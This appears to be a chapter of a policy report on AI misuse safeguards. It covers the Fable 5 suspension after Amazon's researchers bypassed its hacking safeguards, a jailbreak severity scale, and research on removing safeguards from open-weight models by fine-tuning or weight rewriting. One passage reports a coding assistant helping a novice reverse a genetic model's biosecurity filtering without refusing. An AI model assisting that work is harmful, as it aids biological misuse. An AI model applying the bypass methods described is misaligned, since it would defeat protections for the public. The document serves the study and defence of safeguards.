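If safeguards have to stop all misuse, there has been no measurable progress. The UK institute broke every system in its 2025 report, and after another year of work on defences, it still broke GPT-5.6 in each round of testing before launch. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test, but that test left out adaptive attacks, so it can't show that either model would stop all misuse. Where a single misuse would be catastrophic, better safeguards have at most made the catastrophe less likely.

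The record is better if the aim is to make attacks harder. A single public method was once enough to break a leading model, but 1,500 combinations of mostly public methods failed to produce a universal jailbreak of the two strongest models in July 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences are therefore much stronger than they used to be against people who rely on others' jailbreaks. The change is less clear for specialists, who in 2026 still broke GPT-5.6's safeguards on hacking within hours in some cases. Even that may be progress for hacking, since Davies' team had once needed only about ten minutes for most subjects other than biology. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.2 shows that a company has to keep working to maintain such gains.

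Stronger safeguards have delayed misuse mainly for abilities that only the best-defended models have. A novice who wants those abilities may now have to wait until someone publishes a jailbreak or another company builds an equally capable model. The safeguards on Fable 5 caused almost no delay for people seeking help that Grok 4.5 could already give in July. Safeguards will do as little to delay misuse of the newest abilities if a company with weak safeguards catches up, because attackers can then use whichever model is easier to break.

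## Which jailbreaks matter: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Jailbreaks differ in what they unlock as well as in how hard they are to find. One may get a model to do routine work that its filters wrongly treat as suspicious, while another may get it to write a complete attack. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how much a single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 mattered, and customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

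### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested it that week and found a way past its safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that other companies' leading models were also a concern. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

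On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify this. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat letting a foreigner use controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within five hours of receiving the letter. It was the first time the US government had stepped in to limit the release of a leading AI model.

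On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to watch for security problems, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

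### What the technique unlocked

Amazon's report is not public. The company said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. The fullest description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request.

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers still got it to produce repairs. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and the most valuable thing a model can do for security. Kahn (2026) counters in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair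 it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws.

Anthropic's main defence was that attackers didn't need Fable 5 for this. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

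Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June. It said nobody had found a universal one.

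The label "minor" fits the search for flaws better than it fits the exploit. Anthropic's rules treat writing exploits as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block. If jailbreaks are judged by the type of request, Amazon's researchers had found a narrow harmful one, at least in that case. It looks minor only if one also considers how easily an attacker could get the same code elsewhere.

Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete, because it shows that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got, but not that they could match the most the technique could have produced. Much of the test code contained flaws that were already public, which a weaker model might well recognise. A better test would use the technique to look for difficult, undiscovered flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't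 describe such a test.

Anthropic was judging its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public, so outside opinions matter. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to the technical staff involved, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). This supports Anthropic's account, but Stamos also organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals signed, including Moussouris. Nobody without a stake in the argument has published an assessment of Amazon's report.

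### What the government was worried about

The White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

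In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export controls, whether Jassy's warning had led to the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks of the model spreading, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, makes such assessments.

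CAISI's assessment isn't public either. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be valuable support from an outside tester, but the only account of it is Anthropic's. CAISI may not have been free to publish its own. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

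If Anthropic reported CAISI's view accurately, weak safeguards don't explain the order well. The government seems to have worried more about the model's capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't the same kind of threat because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by what it had unlocked so far, while the government was considering what someone might unlock next.

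There is some evidence that a small jailbreak can lead to a large one. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers found several universal jailbreaks of the company's earlier safeguards, one of them by using an automated system to keep improving a less effective jailbreak. This makes the government's concern reasonable, but it doesn't show that Amazon's technique could have led to a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's July tests found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which suggests that developing one would have been hard, although FAR.AI didn't use adaptive attacks.

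Other disputes may have influenced the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. The administration was also fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the matter with it.

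The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being the main reason for it, so the case is a poor guide to how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government acts. The outcome is more informative, because officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they accepted a new classifier and a set of promises.

### The repair and its price

The new classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure how well it would stop a new technique. Anthropic said that when the reported technique got through, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

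Anthropic didn't publish how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier interrupted. Even a small increase can affect many people, because honest programmers far outnumber attackers.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction was too pessimistic, since the classifier did block the technique, but the second was largely right. After the model returned, Moussouris complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" stopped defenders from finding flaws while their adversaries kept working.

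Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June was therefore available without one three months later.

Because Fable 5 is a closed model, Anthropic could withdraw it from every customer in an evening, change its safeguards and then restore access. But withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws in critical software, and a British member of parliament said hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5.

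A closed model also stays vulnerable if its developer doesn't act on a report. On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) published a security researcher's complaint that bypasses described in July still worked and that Anthropic didn't answer emails about them. This is one person's allegation, and the bypasses may be minor ones that the company chose not to prioritise. If so, Anthropic and the researcher disagree about severity, much as Anthropic and the government did in June.

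### A scale for severity

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with other companies to rate jailbreaks that help with hacking. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get its level.

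| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools give the same help | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on only one software flaw | It works on many different tasks |
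| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the jailbreak can turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the process and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

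Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software that programs across the internet relied on to record their activity. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have known a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to repair. The technique would score zero for breadth if it worked only on that flaw. But reviewers could still raise the final level, because the draft lists a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

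Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Log4Shell is now famous and every security scanner detects it, so the attacker's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model's output is the same in both cases, but the tools available without the jailbreak have changed.

By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score at or near zero for capability gain. It would probably score high on ease, since Anthropic called it simple, but that wouldn't matter if capability gain were zero. The scale therefore gives the most weight to the point Anthropic had stressed in its dispute with the government. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it also lets a company dismiss a report entirely by showing that weaker models do the same thing.

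### Who sets the baseline

Someone has to choose the tools for comparison when scoring capability gain, and Anthropic's draft doesn't specify who. In June, Anthropic made the comparison itself. A developer has an interest in finding that other models can do the same work, especially if a high score might get its product suspended.

The government could set its own baseline. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what leading models can do. Officials could then check a company's comparison, but outsiders could not check either the comparison or the classified baseline. An industry body could also set the baseline. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reported that in November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI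 companies, proposed a rating system that also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use. Shared rules would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient comparison, though the members would all have an interest in lenient rules.

Reviewers also need a rule on whether jailbroken models belong in the baseline. In June, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without any bypass. Comparing against models that haven't been jailbroken is fairest, because an attacker would only have had to ask them. If jailbroken models count too, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of jailbreaks at every other company. For example, Grok 4.5 is easy to jailbreak, so a jailbreak of a rival's model that gave no more help than a jailbroken Grok 4.5 could score zero for capability gain, even though the rival had tried much harder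 to prevent it.

A jailbreak's severity score can therefore fall to zero either because defenders can repair their systems or because other models are unguarded, but only the first leaves the public better off. The Log4Shell example covers only the first case, since Log4Shell became less dangerous because defenders learned about it and could repair their systems. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, attackers gained a new source of help and nobody's systems became safer.

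The marginal-risk test for open models has the same weakness. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with poor safeguards in the same week. Each could rate jailbreaks of its own model CJS-0 by pointing to the other, even though together they had made a new ability available to criminals. Governments should therefore keep both the original and updated scores, and record which tools the reviewers used for comparison.

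0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes almost the opposite approach to other models, and proposes rating a technique as more serious if it works on many of them. A technique that breaks ten companies' models would get a high rating because all ten have to repair their safeguards. On Anthropic's scale, it might get a low rating because an attacker who can't use it on one model can use it on the other nine. 0DIN's approach is better for judging how much repair work a technique creates, and Anthropic's is better for judging how much one repair would achieve.

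### Eleven jailbreaks and 130

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5 on launch day. The suspension cut the tests short, so 11 is a minimum. Even so, the drop from 130 suggests that Anthropic had become much better at stopping known attacks, though it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist new ones.

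The government's order covered Fable 5, which had the fewest known jailbreaks of the three models, and left both Opus models on sale. This makes sense only if the number of jailbreaks matters less than what they might unlock. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could unlock hacking skills that the Opus models didn't have, and that even 130 jailbreaks of Opus 4.7 therefore couldn't provide.

A count of jailbreaks also depends on what people call a jailbreak. Soon after the launch, in a separate incident, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon's technique and each universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 would count equally, although the institute's jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks, while Amazon's technique produced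 one exploit and repairs for flaws that weaker models could also find.

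## Can safeguards survive once a model's weights are public?

No known safeguard reliably survives a determined person who has the model's weights. Some safeguards take more effort to remove than others, and refusal training takes very little. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has held up best, but two papers from October 2026 weakened the case for it.

### Why refusals come off

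Refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Someone who wants to undo it only has to change when the model refuses, without teaching it any chemistry or biology. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, ten examples were enough to do this.

Most users don't have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The largest models are harder to alter because the work takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But a professional team can remove the safeguards from one and publish the result, and then anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

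Developers sometimes publish classifiers alongside the weights. These help an honest business avoid accidents, but a malicious user can leave them off. Developers also can't repair copies people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That August it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn those copies.

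### Training a model to resist or forget

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard harder to remove. In one common version, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack makes less progress. Ideally, removing the safeguard would then take almost as much work as training a new model.

Nobody has come close to building safeguards that survive once a model's weights are public. Casper and colleagues found that when outside researchers attack these defences, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. One likely reason is that developers train against only a few kinds of attack, so other kinds may still work. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

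Unlearning is meant to delete knowledge that a model already has. Typically, the developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its performance on everything else. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal numbers when they appear to relate to the forbidden subject. These methods can work well until someone alters the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. Those examples can't have taught the model the missing knowledge, so unlearning must have hidden it rather than deleted it.

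Some researchers propose teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that its instructions won't work even if someone stops it from refusing. Casper and colleagues report that such edits often don't change the model's answers to related questions, and can make it wrong about related facts it previously got right.

Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training and remove that part before release. The developer could then give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one. Redwood Research proposed a similar arrangement for biology, but this approach would not require training two models. So far, researchers have shown it only at small scale.

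### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering knowledge out of the training data avoids the problem of deleting it later, because the model never acquires it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch to test how well filtering works. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a final phase that used higher-quality text. A weaker filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones, and removed about 5% of that phase's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the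 model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on expert-written questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. When the models answered without seeing the answer options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also resisted tampering much better than models with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of their knowledge of biological threats, but quickly undid circuit breaking.

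The word "stops" is too strong in the University of Oxford's headline for the work, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025). Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train the model, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one long run of this kind needs about $50 of computing, and that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

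Getting the text for fine-tuning could be harder than getting the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and a truly dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. This could stop an amateur working alone, but once someone has made such a collection, others can copy it, just as they can copy a jailbreak or a model stripped of its safeguards.

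An attacker can also give a model the missing information without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 questions about biological threats from the abstracts of scientific papers. They gave their own models each question with the passage that contained its answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages this way, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

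This weakness matters more now that models can search the web. Filtering can still help, because a model working on a real project is rarely given the right passage. Human experts are better than novices at finding and judging technical documents, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering training data works better on facts than on behaviour. For example, models trained without toxic text don't consistently resist later attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas a technical fact may appear in only a few documents.

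A real filter may also miss a lot. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on weapons of mass destruction from the training data of experimental Anthropic models. On a test of harmful knowledge, the filtering reduced the models' margin above random guessing by 33%. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 40% (invented figures), the filtered model would score 35%. The filtered models kept their useful abilities, but also much of the harmful knowledge.

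### Missing knowledge can return quickly

A test may show that a model lacks some knowledge without showing how long the model would take to learn it. A trained chemist and someone who has never studied chemistry might both know nothing about a particular poison, but the chemist could learn about it in an afternoon.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that completely lacks a piece of knowledge but gains it in one training step. The model has a single weight, *a*. Its input, *x*, is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x*, and the model's answer is *a* times *x*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0, it always answers 0, so its output reveals nothing about the correct answer. The training error is ½(*a* − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step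 of size 1 raises *a* to 1 and the model gets every answer right. One step is enough because the input already contains everything the model needs.

In large models, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 12. It could store 12 as 3 × 4 or as 1 × 12. Adding 0.1 to the first number raises the product by 0.4 in one case and by 1.2 in the other. Fine-tuning makes many small changes of this kind, so two models that give the same answers can learn at different speeds.

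In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues reported that this could explain the apparent resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights of the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter without changing either model's answers. They then fine-tuned both originals and both rewritten versions on questions about dangerous biology, with three runs for each.

| Model | Updates needed to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on training questions | Final score on new questions |
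|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The unfiltered model had seen all the dangerous material, but after its weights were rewritten, it took longer to retrain than the filtered model. Slow retraining is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. It is also poor evidence that a model is secure, because an attacker can rewrite the weights before fine-tuning, with little computing and no extra data.

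Rosati and colleagues go too far when they call the earlier results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. The rewritten filtered model caught up on the questions used for training, but it still scored six points lower on new ones. This gap could be due to chance, since there were only three runs and their results differed widely, or filtering could still have made the subject harder to learn. The fine-tuning lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study. The experiment shows that the filter's advantage can shrink or disappear in a short attack, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

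Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues claim more cautiously that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, but that removing information doesn't guarantee a slowdown. To guarantee one, a developer would also have to show that no low-compute rewriting of the weights makes the model learn much faster.

### The test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viruses out of the training data because the same predictions could help someone design a dangerous virus.

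The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. Filtering reduced the models' skill with viral proteins and barely affected their skill with others. As the models got larger, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as the unfiltered ones did, but 99% as much skill at predicting mutations in other proteins.

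Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one on which the unfiltered models performed best. Filtering had almost no effect on predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza. A developer that looked only at the average could easily overestimate the protection against a particular virus.

Fine-tuning on the proteins that had been filtered out restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. On its blog, UK AISI called this kind of filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning."

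Larger models cost more to restore. Restoring the model with 3 billion weights took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring the one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a serious obstacle to restoring much larger models. It would have to rise a long way, since a hundredfold increase would bring it only to about $8,000.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports a similar problem in other biological models, where dangerous knowledge returned with little effort or had never fully disappeared. Fine-tuning also takes less expertise than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person with no expertise in biology who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to reverse the filtering of a genetic model in a weekend. The tool never refused to help. A safeguard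 on an open model can depend partly on whether closed models will help someone remove it.

These tests measured how well the restored models predict properties of proteins, so they don't show that anyone could build a weapon with them. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. Protein data is also a hard case for filtering because most of it is public, so an attacker can easily find what the developer left out.

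Maiwald and colleagues suggest that restricting access to new and especially dangerous data might work better than filtering alone, because their models mostly needed data about a particular family of viruses to become good at modelling its proteins. Such restrictions wouldn't help with data that is already public. The protection would also be incomplete, because some of the models' skill at predicting viral mutations came back when the researchers fine-tuned them only on non-viral proteins.

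### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can instead assume that every safeguard will fail and assess how dangerous the model would then be. If that danger is acceptable, the developer can publish the weights without relying on refusals or filters.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*). It went further than removing refusals because a determined attacker might also teach the model new skills.

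OpenAI tested whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, one level below "Critical" on OpenAI's scale. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even OpenAI's own advanced training methods didn't raise it to High in either field. The altered model also did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models on biology tests. On most of them, at least one existing model did about as well, so the company concluded that the release wouldn't add much to what was already available. Both results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

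OpenAI's test of a retrained model is better evidence than a test of the unaltered model, which mainly shows how the model behaves when nobody modifies it. OpenAI probably also had better tools and more skill than most attackers. But the test can't rule out that someone will later find a better training method, and the company can't take the model back after release. A developer therefore needs its worst-case result to be well below the level it considers dangerous.

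The comparison with other open models tests only marginal risk, so it can miss small increases that add up over many releases. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold is more useful here because it doesn't depend on what other companies have published.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine how it had tested whether gpt-oss could reach High capability. One of them was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed the testing method but didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and that decision remained OpenAI's.

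### Few developers have reported such a test

In October 2025 Casper and colleagues examined the public documents for ten of the most popular open-weight model families released that year, one from each developer. The documents for six families mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety, though some of those passages concerned later stages of training. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only those for gpt-oss reported tests of what the model could do after deliberate tampering.

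Some developers may have run such tests without publishing them, and others may have started since. But outsiders can't rely on a test they don't know about. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have little commercial reason to invest in this work, since even a good safeguard resists only a limited amount of tampering.

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 says developers should treat worst-case tests as a necessary step before publishing a model's weights. These tests use adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers retrain the model to be as dangerous as they can make it. The framework also says auditors should have full access to the weights, because they can't test the effects of tampering by asking the model questions, and that developers should repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the model or its training.

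The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model if the risk would be broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow model should be released gradually or with restrictions, for example to vetted researchers first. If a model crosses a red line, such as those for hacking or biological threats, the developer should suspend the release and reassess it. Under the framework, an open model would also count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor or restrict its use.

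These rules are sensible, but they are recommendations, and each developer would largely judge its own models. They also leave a lot open, even for Z.ai's own release. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release, in which security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights. It says safety evaluations were complete by then, but not whether they included adversarial fine-tuning.

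Thinking Machines, another company that publishes weights, proposes a similar path in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It says developers should widen access in stages and, at each stage, choose the most open option that the evidence supports. That evidence is difficult to get. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists an unsolved problem that is central to any worst-case test: predicting how safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or computing on them.

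### Where filtering could be enough

Filtering training data is most promising when harmful use depends on precise facts that appear in few documents, that attackers can't easily find, and that hardly any honest user needs. Some specialised knowledge about biological and chemical weapons may meet all three conditions. Leaving it out could keep an open model from giving much help to a novice who doesn't know what to look for. State laboratories and well-funded groups could probably supply the missing material, so filtering would mainly delay them.

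The conditions don't hold in every area of biology. Someone can restore a protein model's knowledge with public data for less than $80. Much of what a weapon-maker would ask a language model about is also ordinary laboratory practice, and removing all of it would leave the model of little use to biologists.

Hacking is the hardest case because it fails all three conditions. Finding a flaw to exploit takes nearly the same skill as finding one to repair, and both rely on a good understanding of how programs work. A developer could leave malicious code and descriptions of attacks out of the training data, but a model that is excellent at programming would still have most of what it needs. Like the trained chemist, it would need only a little further study to learn the missing subject. The material is easy to find, since security researchers publish software flaws so that people can fix them.

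Casper and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can remove a model's hacking skill and keep its programming skill strong. Until someone does, a developer that finds its model dangerously good at hacking can't count on any safeguard to hold once the weights are public. The developer can only withhold the weights or delay publishing them while defenders prepare.

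## How much time the lead of closed models gives defenders

Safeguards on a closed model delay misuse only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model. But without safeguards there would be no adaptation buffer, because everyone would get the ability on the day of release.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why the lag can't protect the public permanently. The cost of matching any given level of ability falls so fast that, Toner says, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Similarly, if bombs needed less uranium each year, inspectors could begin by watching a few large plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

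Toner would therefore put more effort into using the buffer than into stopping the spread of dangerous models indefinitely. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and forecasters can do so by spotting dangerous abilities early, so that defenders start sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more work on adaptation, alongside limits on the models themselves. Toner admits that the plan could fail if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking.

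### The July 2026 measurement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models.

Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could solve the easiest, while the eight hardest required more than ten years' experience. The institute also tested the models on simulated networks. The main one, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

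| Open model | Closed models it matched on the short tasks | Lag on the short tasks | Progress through The Last Ones | Price of a 100-million-token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

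AISI concluded that recent open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Seven months understates how far DeepSeek's V4-Pro was behind the leaders on the simulated network, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was new. The apparent narrowing is based on only two recent models, and the old and new ranges overlap.

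The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 is more reliable. In a separate assessment, the US testing centre CAISI also found the model's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. AISI has less confidence in the network results, because it has far fewer networks than short tasks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long project. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

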